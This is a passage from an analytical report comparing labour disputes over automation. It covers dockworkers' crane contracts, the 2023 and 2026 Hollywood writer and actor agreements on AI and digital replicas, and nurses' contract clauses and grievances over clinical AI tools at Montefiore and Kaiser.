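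The added jobs also require different skills. In New Jersey, the new workers will maintain the cranes rather than operate them. The employers' claim that technology creates jobs is true of these maintenance jobs, and could be true of the ports as a whole if the extra capacity attracted enough cargo. But the claim leaves out the operators that conventional cranes would have needed.

*U.S. dockworkers approve a 6-year contract that will avoid a strike* (Wiseman, 2025) reports that members approved the contract on 25 February 2025 with nearly 99% in favour. Top pay would rise from $39 to $63 an hour. This large raise makes the vote hard to interpret, because members who disliked the crane terms may have voted for the money. Some members complained to Labor Notes that they had little information about the deal and little say in it. The union's leaders had an extra reason to value the royalties,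 because the ILA takes 10% of them in dues, compared with 0.9% of regular pay.

### What the two coasts accepted

Port employers described their machines in more reassuring terms in 2024 than in 1960. The 1960 agreement referred openly to "labor-saving devices" and unnecessary workers, and the ILWU signed it without a strike. In 2024 employers said that modernisation would make ports more competitive, but the ILA went on strike and settled only after they had offered money and a veto on full automation. If calling a machine a complement were enough to reduce resistance, the ILA would have been less likely to strike than the ILWU. But the two unions had different histories, and the ILA had already seen how containers affected its members over 60 years.

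Contract terms seem to have affected how far automation went. Fully autonomous cranes operate in the United States only on the Pacific coast, where the ILWU has a separate agreement with employers. At one terminal in Long Beach, autonomous cranes and trucks have entirely replaced human operators. The ILA's contract rules out such automation from Maine to Texas. Pacific coast longshoremen aren't obviously worse off because of automation, since many were earning six-figure salaries by 2012, but fewer conventional jobs remain for the next generation.

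Direct evidence of what individual dockworkers believed is scarce, so the second row of this table relies on their unions' demands and statements.

| | Pacific coast, 1960–73 | Atlantic and Gulf coasts, 1959–85 | Atlantic and Gulf coasts, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' frame | Efficient work with labour-saving devices | Free use of containers | Modernisation that creates jobs |
| Workers' belief | Machines were inevitable and would reduce work | Containers would take work off the piers | Semi-automated cranes would replace operators |
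| Displacement | Hours up until 1966, then down sharply | A much smaller workforce, with the heaviest losses in Manhattan and Brooklyn | Fewer operators per crane; total effect not yet known |
| Leverage | One union for the coast, weakened as packing moved inland | One union for the coast, weakened by cheaper southern ports | Strong, with support from the president-elect |
| Terms | $29 million, no layoffs and an income guarantee, which lapsed in 1966 and returned in 1972 | Royalties, guaranteed income and some of the packing | A 62% raise, no full automation and one added job per semi-automated crane |
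| Pace | New methods from 1960, containers mostly after 1967 | New York's container share doubled from 1967 to 1970 | Three semi-automated terminals by January 2025, with more cranes planned |

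## Screenwriters and actors in 2023 and 2026

Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, which few studios were using yet. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents screenwriters, was on strike for 148 days from 2 May. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, began a 118-day strike in July. Both unions bargained with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for the major studios and streaming services, and both won detailed rules on AI. Those contracts ran out in 2026, and neither union went on strike, although AI had become far more capable by then.

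### What writers and actors feared

The writers' and actors' unions both saw AI as a potentially existential threat, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023). Writers worried mainly about generative AI, which can produce a script, while actors worried about software that could copy their voices, movements and facial expressions.

At worst, a studio could use AI to write a script and hire no writer. With the chatbots of 2023, a studio was more likely to generate a rough draft and pay a writer to fix it. The writer would still have a job, but studios pay less for a rewrite than for an original screenplay, and a writer who loses part of the credit also loses part of the later income. Writers also objected to studios training AI on their old scripts. As in Cullen and colleagues' model, their past work could improve the AI they competed with.

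An actor could lose work to a copy of themselves, known as a digital replica. A studio could scan someone hired for one day, then use the replica in scenes that would have needed the actor for a week, or in its next film. The studio could also generate a synthetic performer, a realistic human figure that doesn't resemble any identifiable person. No individual actor can block this by refusing consent, as they can with a replica.

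Most of the writers' dispute was about issues other than AI. The WGA (2023) listed 15 demands unresolved on 1 May, and AI was the last. The others covered pay, health contributions, the number of writers on each series and residuals, which are payments for later showings of a film or programme. The guild put the cost of its demands at $429 million a year and the studios' offer at $86 million. A gap that large could easily have led to a strike even without the AI demand.

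The guild also wanted a series with eight episodes to employ at least seven writers, because streaming services had been offering short jobs on small teams. The AMPTP (2023) called this "a hiring quota". Like the dockworkers' rules on crew size, this minimum would have stopped employers from using AI, or any other machine, to get by with fewer writers.

### How AI moved up the agenda

The guild first demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts or serve as source material, and that studios not train AI on work covered by the contract. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology. They argued that it was too early to address AI and preferred to wait until 2026, according to Fortune (2023).

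On 4 May the AMPTP said that writers themselves wanted to use AI "as part of their creative process". It added that the existing contract already defined a writer as a person, and that the rest needed more discussion. The AMPTP thus presented AI as a complement, but it did not promise that studios wouldn't use AI in a writer's place.

The studios' refusal to negotiate was weak evidence that they planned to replace anyone, though writers could reasonably take it as a bad sign. Studios have long been reluctant to accept contract language on technology that has no established use, and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* attributes the 2023 impasse over AI to this reluctance.

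By August the studios had changed their position. In their offer of 11 August, which the AMPTP (2023) made public, they agreed that AI output was not a writer's work, that it would not reduce a writer's pay or credit, that studios would disclose it and that nobody would have to write with AI. The Washington Times (2023) reported that negotiators were willing to give way on AI and staffing but not on residuals.

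The guild kept striking for almost seven more weeks. It called the offer "neither nothing, nor nearly enough" in its *Negotiations Update* (2023). LAist's *WGA Says Studios Are Trying to Get Striking Writers to Cave* reports that the guild also complained of loopholes that left writers exposed to "existential threats". The two sides exchanged new AI proposals on 16 and 17 August, according to an AMPTP timeline (2023).

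The final contract, agreed in September, improved the AI terms somewhat, but it also added a streaming payment. The studios had refused such a payment in May and offered only confidential viewing figures in August. WGA's *2023 MBA MOA* (2023), the settlement memorandum, gives writers a bonus if a streaming show's views in its first 90 days reach 20% of the service's US subscribers. In its example, people watch 70 million hours of a 5.8-hour season, which counts as about 12 million views. On a service with 50 million subscribers, that is 24%, so the writers share a bonus of about $90,000.

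The studios may have found it easier to concede on AI because they had their own reason to keep human writers. The AMPTP pointed out in May that AI-generated material can't be copyrighted, so a studio that wants to own its scripts needs a person to write them, or at least to do much of the writing. Money was probably the main reason the writers' strike began and lasted as long as it did, although AI had become one of the issues on which the guild needed an agreement before it could settle.

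Members approved the contract with 99% in favour, NPR (2023) reported.

### The rules for writers

The contract starts from the principle that AI is not a person and so cannot be a writer. What it produces is therefore not "literary material", the category that determines pay and credit under the contract. Several rules follow:

- A studio that gives a writer AI-generated text to work from must disclose that it is AI-generated.
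- A writer who reworks an AI-generated screenplay earns at least the full fee for an original screenplay, not the lower fee for a rewrite.
- The AI text does not count as source material when the guild decides on credit. It also can't cost the writer "separated rights", which the original writer of a script keeps, such as payment for sequels.
- A writer may use AI if the company consents, and the result still counts as the writer's own literary material.
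- A company cannot require a writer to use AI to write, but it can require a program that checks for plagiarism.

Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for an original screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without these rules, it could save $60,000 by generating a draft and paying a writer to rewrite it, but the rules require it to pay the writer the full $100,000. The studio can still start from an AI draft if that is faster or gives the writer a useful idea, but it can't use the draft to cut the writer's fee. The rules cover only unpublished AI text, and companies promise not to publish such text just to escape them.

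Studios kept much of their control. They can refuse to let a writer use AI for any reason, including a risk to copyright. The AI article also doesn't prohibit a studio from generating a script and filming it without a writer, though the studio might have no copyright in the script. In May the guild had demanded that AI not write scripts at all, but it settled for a rule that makes AI-written scripts unattractive to studios that want to hire writers to work on them.

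The guild also failed to stop studios from training AI on scripts the studios own. Both sides kept whatever legal rights they had, so writers could still argue in court that training on their work was unlawful. Companies agreed to meet the guild at least twice a year, if it asked, to discuss how they used AI.

### The rules for actors

Under SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA*, a studio that wants to scan an actor must usually give 48 hours' notice, get the actor's signed consent and pay for the actor's time. It needs consent again to use the replica in new material, with a "reasonably specific" description of what the replica will do. It doesn't need consent if the scene stays substantially as the actor performed it or as the script described it.

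The studio must also pay the actor for the days that the replica saves. If an actor who earns $1,500 a day works for one day and the replica appears in scenes that would have taken another four, the actor earns $7,500, the same as for five days on set. The actor also receives residuals. The studio must estimate the number of days in good faith. It owes nothing extra if the actor's contract already covered those days, as contracts for regular cast members often do.

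The replica substitutes for the actor's time, but the actor is paid for its use. The studio can still save on crew, sets and reshoots, and the actor may be free to take another job. When recordings replaced live work, American musicians received only a collective fund, whereas under these terms the payment goes to the individual actor whose work is replaced.

To use a replica in a different film, the studio must negotiate a separate fee and get the actor's consent after hiring them for the first job. The exception is a set of films named in advance, such as a trilogy. The timing matters because an actor who badly needs a part has little power to refuse when signing the first contract. Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Regulations* warns that people early in their careers may feel pressure to accept a big offer. They may also feel pressure to accept the scan itself, since studios can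 ask for it when hiring them.

The union contract covers background actors, who fill out crowds, only up to a certain number per scene. A studio cannot use digital replicas to avoid hiring actors up to that number, but it can still fill the rest of a crowd digitally.

The rules on synthetic performers were much weaker. A studio that used one in place of an actor only had to notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". If it used a named actor's facial features in the prompt and the result was recognisable, it needed that actor's consent. Before the vote, the actor Justine Bateman complained to MSNBC that the union could not represent a synthetic actor, and compared the deal to negotiating on behalf of non-union actors. About 78% of those who voted approved the contract, compared with the writers' 99%.

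AI was more clearly the main issue when SAG-AFTRA's video-game performers went on strike on 26 July 2024. The companies said they had already agreed with the union on 24 of 25 proposals, including pay. One obstacle was whether the AI rules would protect performers who supply only movement, such as stunt performers whose motion a company records and gives to a digital character. The union suspended the strike in June 2025, after almost 11 months, and about 95% of voters approved a contract the following month. The contract requires disclosure and consent for AI replicas and lets performers suspend their consent during a strike. This strike is better evidence than the 2023 strikes that performers will stop work over AI itself. But many of the performers could still work for companies that had signed interim agreements with the union, so they lost less by staying on strike than film actors had.

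### New contracts without a strike

In 2026 the writers reached a deal about a month before their contract expired, and many in the industry were relieved, as Ulaby (2026) reported for NPR. The writers ratified the deal on 24 April by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38%, according to WGA East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). The actors ratified theirs on 4 June with 91.42% in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three.

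The writers kept their 2023 protections and gained one new rule. A studio must now notify the guild if it licenses scripts to train AI. If the guild asks, the studio must also discuss the licence, including payment for writers, "if any". WGA's *2026 MBA MOA* (2026) limits the rule to cases in which an unaffiliated company pays the studio and uses the scripts to train an AI system that it offers to the public. A studio therefore need not notify the guild if it trains its own model for internal use or gives the scripts away.

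The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026) describes the AI section as "fairly light" and says it makes licensing only slightly more onerous. That seems right, since the guild had demanded a ban on training in 2023 and accepted a notice and a meeting instead in 2026.

The actors gained much more. Studios had learned to make a replica from ordinary film footage without scanning anyone, and the new contract gives those replicas the same protections. Other changes appear in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026):

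- Replicas that the studio did not create itself, such as one an actor already owns, now earn at least the daily minimum and residuals. In 2023 the fee was open to negotiation.
- From July 2027, a studio needs consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language.
- A studio can't use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work.

The last of these protects the union's leverage, because a studio that could finish a film with replicas would lose much less from a strike.

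SAG-AFTRA was expected to propose a payment for the use of synthetic performers, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" in the industry after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A producer who used a synthetic performer would have paid the union what an actor would have earned, and so saved nothing on wages. The studios refused, saying synthetic performers were still hypothetical for them. The union had already won terms with a similar purpose for commercials in its 2025 contract, which SAG-AFTRA said aimed to remove the economic advantages of synthetic performers.

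Film and television studios agreed not to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" over both a real actor and a digital replica. They must notify the union and bargain with it before using one. If a studio breaks these rules, the union can ask an arbitrator for more in damages than an actor would have earned.

TheWrap reports that the contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that this uncertainty is itself a deterrent, and expects a dispute to take about a month, which a producer would have to build into the schedule. For example, a producer who would save $5,000 by using a synthetic performer, but sees a one-in-four chance of paying $20,000 in damages, would gain nothing on average. But if arbitrators accept almost any artistic reason, the deterrent will mostly disappear,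 whereas a tax would have kept deterring producers.

### Why neither union went on strike

Screenwriters and actors resisted less in 2026 than in 2023, even though AI had become more capable, so greater capability alone was not enough to increase resistance. The case is a useful addition to the famous strikes because these workers were also frightened but did not strike. However, several things had changed at once between the two years.

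The earlier rules probably helped, because writers no longer had to fight for the right to full pay when they reworked an AI draft, and actors could build on an existing system of consent and payment. This explanation fits the actors better than the writers, who settled even though they still had no protection against studios training AI on their scripts, an issue they had cared about in 2023.

The writers' health plan also urgently needed money, and a strike would have cut off its income because studios fund it with a percentage of what writers earn. The plan lost $122 million over 2023 and 2024, partly because the previous strike had reduced work, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026). The WGA (2026) called the plan a key focus of the talks and expected the contract to bring it at least $321 million more over four years,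 $280 million of it from the companies. In exchange, writers accepted higher premiums and will have to earn about $7,000 more a year to qualify for cover.

The actors settled too, which the health plan can't explain, but both groups had been through long strikes and faced the same shrinking industry. Fewer productions mean fewer other jobs and smaller savings, which make a strike harder to survive. The pay terms suggest writers were in a weaker position than in 2023. Most of their minimum rates rise by 1.5% in the first year and 3% in each of the next three, whereas by August 2023 the studios had offered 5%, 4% and 3.5%.

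But the studios wanted to avoid a strike as well. They asked the writers for a five-year contract, according to Screen Daily (2026), and the actors' union says it accepted a fourth year only after employers made it worthwhile. The studios may have offered more, and earlier, because they remembered 2023. If so, there was no strike in 2026 partly because the unions had shown their leverage three years before.

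The evidence that writers and actors felt less threatened by AI in 2026 than in 2023 is weak. Crabtree-Ireland acknowledged that many actors feared losing work to it. The WGA's western branch was facing a strike by its own staff, who wanted AI protections among other things. No published survey compares what members believed in the two years.

The votes don't settle the question either. Only 4,738 of more than 11,000 writers voted, compared with about 9,000 in 2023, and about 19% of eligible actors did, according to Dalton (2026), in *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*. Those who didn't vote may have been satisfied, exhausted or too busy looking for work. Those who did were judging a whole package, as the dockworkers were in 2025. For the actors, it included raises and a plan to merge the union's two pension funds.

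The most likely explanation is that both sides feared another long strike and already had the 2023 rules to extend. The pattern continued in October, when SAG-AFTRA's television animation performers voted about 94.5% to 5% to approve contracts with further AI protections and a 12.6% raise (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

### How studios use AI

Studios are experimenting more with AI, according to TheWrap, but have mostly used it for things other than replacing actors on screen. In July 2025 Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, told investors that a building collapse in the Argentine series *El Eternauta* was made with generative AI in a tenth of the time conventional effects would have taken. Visual effects artists are the most likely to lose work to that kind of AI, and neither contract covers them.

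In September 2024 the studio Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a model on Lionsgate's library for the studio's own use. A similar deal today would probably not require notice under the writers' new rule, because the public could not use the model. The guild has met with every major studio to discuss AI, according to its magazine, Written By, but those meetings can be confidential, so outsiders learn little from them.

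Writers and actors have lost jobs since 2023, but nobody has shown how many of those losses are due to AI rather than to studios making fewer films and series.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' frame | A tool that writers want to use, which needs more discussion | Human performers will remain central, and synthetic ones are hypothetical |
| Workers' belief | AI could threaten their professions | Many actors still feared losing work; no survey shows whether fear had fallen |
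| Displacement | None measured | Fewer jobs across the industry; AI's share unknown |
| Leverage | Strong enough to stop production for months | Weakened by scarce work and a struggling health plan, but studios would pay to avoid a strike |
| Terms | Full pay and credit for writers who rework AI drafts; consent and pay for replicas | The same rules, with notice of some training licences and tighter limits on replicas and synthetic performers |
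| Pace | Studios could use AI at once, subject to the rules | More experiments, but synthetic actors not yet in use at the major studios, by their own account |

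## Nurses and clinical AI

Hospitals usually present AI as help for nurses, and nurses' unions do not object to AI that helps. Yet nurses protested against AI at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health insurer and hospital operator, in 2024, even though both sides praised AI that complements nurses. At the protest, the union leader Michelle Gutierrez Vo said nurses were "all for tech that enhances our skills", according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *California nurses protest ‘untested’ AI as it proliferates in health care* (2024). Kaiser replied that its tools empowered nurses, Local News Matters reported.

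Many of nurses' objections to clinical AI concern patients and who decides on their care. Nurses might therefore oppose a tool even if it eliminated no jobs, which makes it harder to tell how much of their resistance comes from fear of being replaced.

### What the tools do to nursing work

Clinical AI covers several kinds of software, and one tool can assist a nurse with one task while taking over another.

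| Tool | What it does | Work it can assist | Work it can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration alert | Estimates which patients are getting worse | Deciding whom to check first | Some routine checks, if the hospital relies on the alert |
| Acuity and staffing software | Scores how much care patients need and suggests how many nurses to schedule | Planning a shift | A senior nurse's say over staffing, and sometimes a place on the shift |
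| Note-writing software | Drafts patients' records | Documentation | Time spent typing |
| Triage software | Sorts messages, calls or visits by urgency | Clearing routine requests | A nurse's first look at each case |
| Insurance-review software | Gathers records that show why a patient needs treatment | Assembling a case for the insurer | The whole job, if it also judges what to send |

An AI alert can help patients and still add to nurses' work. Suppose 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are about to get dangerously worse, and the alert flags 16 of them along with 98 patients who are fine. Nurses can reach those 16 sooner, but they have to check all 114 patients, and only about one alert in seven is correct. Many hospitals also require nurses to verify other AI recommendations, which uses up some of the time the tools were meant to save.

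Acuity software, which estimates how much care patients need, can reduce the number of nurses on a shift even though it does none of their work. If a ward has 24 patients and each needs three hours of nursing in a 12-hour shift, it needs six nurses. If the software estimates two and a half hours instead, the ward needs only five. A nurse who thinks that estimate is too low is then objecting to both the estimate and short staffing.

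The effect of note-writing software on nursing jobs depends on how the hospital uses the time saved. If the software saves each of 12 nurses an hour per 12-hour shift, the hospital can give them more time for patients or schedule 11 nurses instead. A contract that sets a minimum number of nurses for each ward would rule out the second option, even if it didn't mention AI.

The replacement of nurses and the loss of their judgement are hardest to separate in triage. At Kaiser, a system called Desktop Medicine sorts patients' messages. According to the magazine of National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, messages that don't go to a doctor go to a medical assistant, who decides whether a nurse should see them. Heather Aguirre, a senior nurse, objected that medical assistants have no training in triage.

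In a statement to the US Senate for the same union, Bonnie Castillo argued that employers were using AI to replace nurses' independent judgement with "lower cost staff following algorithmic instructions". AI used this way is what Acemoglu and colleagues call an expertise-levelling technology, and nurses can lose work to it even if it can't do their job alone.

In 2024, Gutierrez Vo described a hypothetical heart patient who asks for a nitroglycerin refill and mentions "some type of chest discomfort". The software might classify the message as a medication request and send it to the pharmacy, whereas a nurse would treat it as urgent. A current AI model would be much more likely to flag the chest pain, but hospitals don't always run current models.

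Union leaders accept that some tools work. Joe-Ann Fergus, executive director of the Massachusetts Nurses Association, told Prism (2026) that AI improves the reading of X-rays. But Fergus worried that clinicians who rely on AI from the start of their careers would never learn to read them on their own, and would be helpless when the system failed. Some managers share nurses' concerns, including Robert Pearl, a former chief executive of Kaiser's medical group, who said so in an interview with KQED.

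### The New York strike and its AI clause

On 12 January 2026, about 15,000 nurses went on strike at three New York City hospital systems (Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian). It was the largest nurses' strike in the city's history. The main issues were staffing, health benefits and violence at work (AJMC, 2026), although nurses had also raised the issue of their jobs being automated.

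Montefiore's nurses were on strike for about a month, though accounts often say 41 days. They approved a three-year contract with 86% in favour, and the last of them were due back by 14 February, according to the New York State Nurses Association's *Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West* (2026). The strike lasted 41 days only at NewYork-Presbyterian, where nurses rejected a first deal and approved another on 21 February, WABC's *Last of NYC's striking nurses to head back to work* (2026) reported.

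The union, known as NYSNA, listed "safeguards against artificial intelligence" as one of eight gains, along with raises of about 4% a year and more nurses. The contracts were the union's first with such safeguards.

The agreement at NewYork-Presbyterian lets nurses use their own clinical judgement when they disagree with an AI recommendation, according to Schreiber (2026), in *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital*. If AI "directly causes a diminishment in the current levels of employees", the hospital and the union must "meet and discuss, in good faith" how to avoid this. Schreiber writes for a socialist site that is hostile to the union's leaders, but the complaint that this wording protects no jobs seems right, because the hospital doesn't have to agree to anything in those discussions.

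Montefiore's clause is similar. Hughes (2026), in *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI*, reports that it requires a meeting if AI reduces staffing or undermines nurses' ability to care for patients. Another provision bars the hospital from requiring nurses to use AI that overrides reasonable clinical decisions. The promise to meet is worth more than an unenforceable one because the union can file a grievance if the hospital breaks it, but it costs the hospital much less than a promise to keep staff on.

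The staffing standards in the same contracts may protect bedside nurses from AI better than the AI clause does, but would presumably do little for nurses who work at a desk.

### Twelve jobs at Montefiore

The clause's first known test at Montefiore involved 12 desk jobs in utilisation review. US insurers often pay only for care they consider medically necessary, so utilisation-review nurses read a patient's chart, assemble the evidence for the treatment, answer the insurer's questions and appeal if it refuses to pay. The World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026) says that this work protects patients from unexpected bills and the hospital from losing income.

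When the 12 nurses returned from the strike, they had to start using a tool from Datavant, a health-data company, to send information to insurers. Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for 39 years, told Prism that the nurses thought the tool was meant to clear the strike backlog. Once the number of cases returned to normal, the hospital told them to keep using it. On 6 May, a union representative warned them that the hospital planned to eliminate their jobs.

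So the nurses thought the tool was temporary help, at least at first. There is no report that the hospital described it that way. Shuler told the Bronx Times (*Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*, 2026) that the work changed without explanation. Even so, other nurses now have reason to be suspicious when a hospital introduces software to help with a backlog.

The layoff letters, dated 28 May, said the jobs would end on 12 July. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reported that the nurses lost their jobs that day, but a NYSNA newsletter (2026) says the layoffs took effect in the week of 4 September. The contract lets nurses use seniority to claim other jobs in the hospital, and some decided to retire instead. Montefiore has eliminated 12 posts, but it isn't clear how many of the nurses left involuntarily.

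The union says AI replaced the nurses. Montefiore calls that account "inaccurate and misleading" and describes the tool as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". Hughes reports that Montefiore executives say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses for the work. Ajita Mathew, another Montefiore nurse, said management had told staff that Datavant was not AI, but Prism reports that Datavant's website describes it as an AI platform. Calling the product AI can help Datavant sell it to hospitals, while Montefiore has good reason to avoid the label because it has just signed an AI clause.

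Both descriptions could be partly accurate, because the job included sending records to insurers, which is paperwork, and choosing which parts of a complicated chart would persuade them, which takes clinical knowledge and judgement. Mathew said managers had described someone "clicking the needed clinicals" in the patient's chart for the insurer, but had not made clear whether a nurse or a machine would do it.

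Suppose the 12 nurses spent 70% of their time gathering and sending records, and the rest judging difficult cases and appealing refusals. Software that did only the paperwork would take over the work of about eight nurses and leave enough for nearly four. Since Montefiore eliminated all 12 posts, either the software or other people now do the remaining work, or nobody does. The hospital hasn't publicly explained which.

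Shuler asked Montefiore to stop the layoffs, keep a licensed nurse on the final review and "use AI to support us instead of replacing us", according to NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026). Shuler was therefore asking the hospital to keep the AI but use it to complement nurses, not replace them.

The union also attacked the deal on privacy grounds, pointing to a data breach at Datavant and the company's reported ties to Palantir, a contractor for US immigration enforcement. Montefiore said the new technology had no connection to Palantir, and the Bronx Times could not confirm a direct link between the companies. Fears about immigration records are unrelated to jobs, but may have brought the nurses more support from politicians and patients in the Bronx.

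Local politicians joined the union's virtual town hall on 1 July, but Montefiore went ahead with the layoffs. Activists planned rallies at hospitals across the country for 4 September, partly in response to the layoffs, according to *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* (2026).

NYSNA has filed two grievances against Montefiore. In the first, the union alleges that Montefiore issued its 45-day layoff notice before meeting with it to discuss how to avoid the impact of the layoffs. Bloomberg Law reported this grievance on 17 July, according to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026). The union filed the second, reported in December, because nurses suspect that managers are doing work the contract reserves for union members. As of 8 December, there was no reported ruling on either grievance.

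### When the label decides whether a clause applies

Montefiore's duty to meet the union depends on whether "artificial intelligence technology" caused the reduction in staff. The same 12 jobs could disappear in ways that the clause doesn't cover:

| Who or what now does the work | Does the AI clause apply? | What else the union could argue |
|---|---|---|
| AI that selects evidence from patients' charts | Yes, if it caused the job cuts | That it overrides clinical judgement |
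| Ordinary software that forwards the records | Probably not | That the hospital broke its rules on layoffs |
| Datavant's staff, by hand | Probably not | That the contract limits outsourcing, if it does |
| Montefiore's managers | No | That the work belongs to union members |

The more work the union can show that managers are doing, the stronger its second grievance becomes, but the harder it is to argue that AI caused all 12 layoffs. Both grievances could succeed if Datavant's AI took over most of the work and managers picked up the rest.

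The hospital also benefits from its uncertainty about the technology, because a union that alleges a breach of contract in US labour arbitration normally has to prove it. NYSNA would have to show what Datavant's software does, but neither the union nor, apparently, the hospital knows. If such uncertainty protects hospitals, they have little reason to ask their contractors what the software does.

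Montefiore's executives may really not know. When union representatives at Kaiser asked for a list of all the AI tools in use, managers replied that providing one might not be feasible. Different parts of Kaiser buy their own technology, and AI can be added to software the hospital already has.

Calling the tool "nonclinical" also matters because, if it only handles paperwork, it can hardly override a clinical decision, so the provision that protects nurses' judgement wouldn't apply either. Shuler disputes this, saying most cases are complex and "don't fit a template".

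A clause could avoid the argument about labels by covering any technology that displaces staff, as Yale's agreement with its clerical union does. Even then, Montefiore could argue that outsourcing, not technology, caused the layoffs. NYSNA might also gain little by winning, because its clause promises only a discussion. An arbitrator might order Montefiore to hold the meeting it skipped, months after the jobs had gone. Nothing in the published wording guarantees that the jobs would be restored.

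### Kaiser's unions, with and without a job guarantee

If nurses mainly fear replacement, a binding promise against layoffs should settle most disputes about AI. Kaiser is a rough test of this. Its contract with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its nurses, technicians and other staff, has long protected them from layoffs caused by restructuring or new technology.

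*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes how the Alliance and Kaiser negotiated over AI. Seventeen representatives from each side met six times between May and August 2025, for two or three days at a time, while the researchers watched. Job security came up only in passing, largely because the existing contract covered it.

Union representatives wanted workers to help define the problem before Kaiser chose a tool. Managers worried that this would slow them down, and that a promise to involve workers from "inception" would lead to many grievances because nobody could say exactly when a project began. Workers also wanted to know whether AI would influence hiring, promotion and discipline.

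Managers and union representatives also disagreed over the word "override". Managers pointed out that the law already requires licensed clinicians to make their own decisions and answer for them. Union representatives replied that this didn't cover unlicensed staff, whose experience might also give them good reason to reject an AI's advice.

Kaiser and its unions agreed to a contract statement that AI shall "complement clinical judgment and professional practice". A task force of five union and five management members will discuss large projects, and more than 3,500 existing teams of workers and managers can suggest uses for AI. Kochan and colleagues note that the statement of values sets no clear, enforceable limits. Kaiser's older promise on layoffs does more than this wording to make the commitment credible.

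These talks fit the view that a job guarantee removes much of the conflict over replacement but leaves the conflict over control, though the evidence is limited. The negotiators had chosen a cooperative form of bargaining, and Kochan and colleagues suspect that they also wanted to appear open to AI. At a conference before the talks, some union members feared that AI would take their jobs, despite the guarantee. Kochan had also advised both sides before observing them, and both could suggest changes to a draft of the report.

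The AI agreement did not prevent later strikes, but these were over other issues and were not resistance to AI. Negotiators approved the agreement on 22 August 2025, and the Alliance unions went on strike for five days in October. One of them, which represents nurses and other clinicians in Southern California and Hawaii, then struck for four weeks in early 2026. They eventually accepted the 21.5% raise over four years that Kaiser had offered in October.

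Kaiser's relations with its other unions are worse. The California Nurses Association, part of National Nurses United, represents nearly 25,000 Kaiser nurses. In National Nurses United's *National Nurse magazine July-August-September 2025* (2025), the association complained about clinic layoffs and untested technology. In July 2026 its members protested outside a hospital leaders' summit in Denver over Kaiser's growing use of AI in patient care, according to KFF Health News (2026).

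Some of these nurses advise patients by telephone. In a CalMatters report reprinted by Piedmont Exedra, seven current and former advice nurses described how Kaiser monitors them. They said managers routinely criticised nurses who spent more than 15 minutes on a call, and that call length affected their monthly scores. Software tried to predict each day whether they were being unproductive, and AI had rated their empathy and tone of voice.

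The seven nurses may not be typical, and their union was about to negotiate a new contract. But their complaint is about losing some control over how they do their jobs, which can happen even if AI replaces no one. For example, a nurse might hurry a frightened patient off the phone to protect a score.

On 18 March 2026, up to 2,400 Kaiser psychologists, social workers and other therapists in California struck for a day over AI, citing patient safety and their own jobs, according to Newser's *Mental Health Staffs Walk Out Over AI Policies* (2026). Nurses joined their picket lines. Romeo (2026) reports in *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* that one triage clinician's team shrank from nine people to three in just over three years, as some of its work moved to automated tools. Automation may not account for all six lost posts.

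Their union also alleges that a Kaiser tool screens mental health patients without a clinician reviewing their answers in real time, in violation of state law, according to CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026). The complaint is again about both replacement and patient safety, because the clinician who is replaced is also the person who would have caught the mistake.

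### Jobs, judgement or staffing

Short staffing best explains why New York's nurses went on strike. It was among the main issues from the first week, while AI was a minor part of the settlement. The nurses won much less on staffing than they wanted. At Mount Sinai Hospital, they asked for 700 more nurses and got 30, according to Schreiber.

Nurses at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital network, also urged their employer to invest in staff when they rallied outside an AI forum in September 2026, shortly before a vote on whether to authorise a strike (Kuchno, 2026, *MGB nurses rally outside AI forum ahead of strike vote*). Money that a hospital spends on software isn't available for nurses, even if the software can't do any nursing.

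Short staffing could make nurses more or less willing to accept AI. On a ward that can't fill its vacancies, a tool that saves time may be welcome and displace nobody. But if nurses think the hospital could hire more people and chooses not to, they may see the same tool as a way to make the shortage permanent. A guaranteed minimum number of nurses would address that fear better than a promise that AI is only an assistant.

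Loss of judgement explains nurses' objections to particular tools, such as Kaiser's message sorting, better than job loss does. Judgement also seems easier to negotiate over than jobs. The New York contracts protect a nurse's right to disagree with AI, and a later contract at a Brooklyn hospital includes "provisions to protect RN clinical judgement", according to NYSNA. Hospitals may agree to such terms readily because, as Kaiser's managers pointed out, licensed nurses are already responsible for their own decisions.

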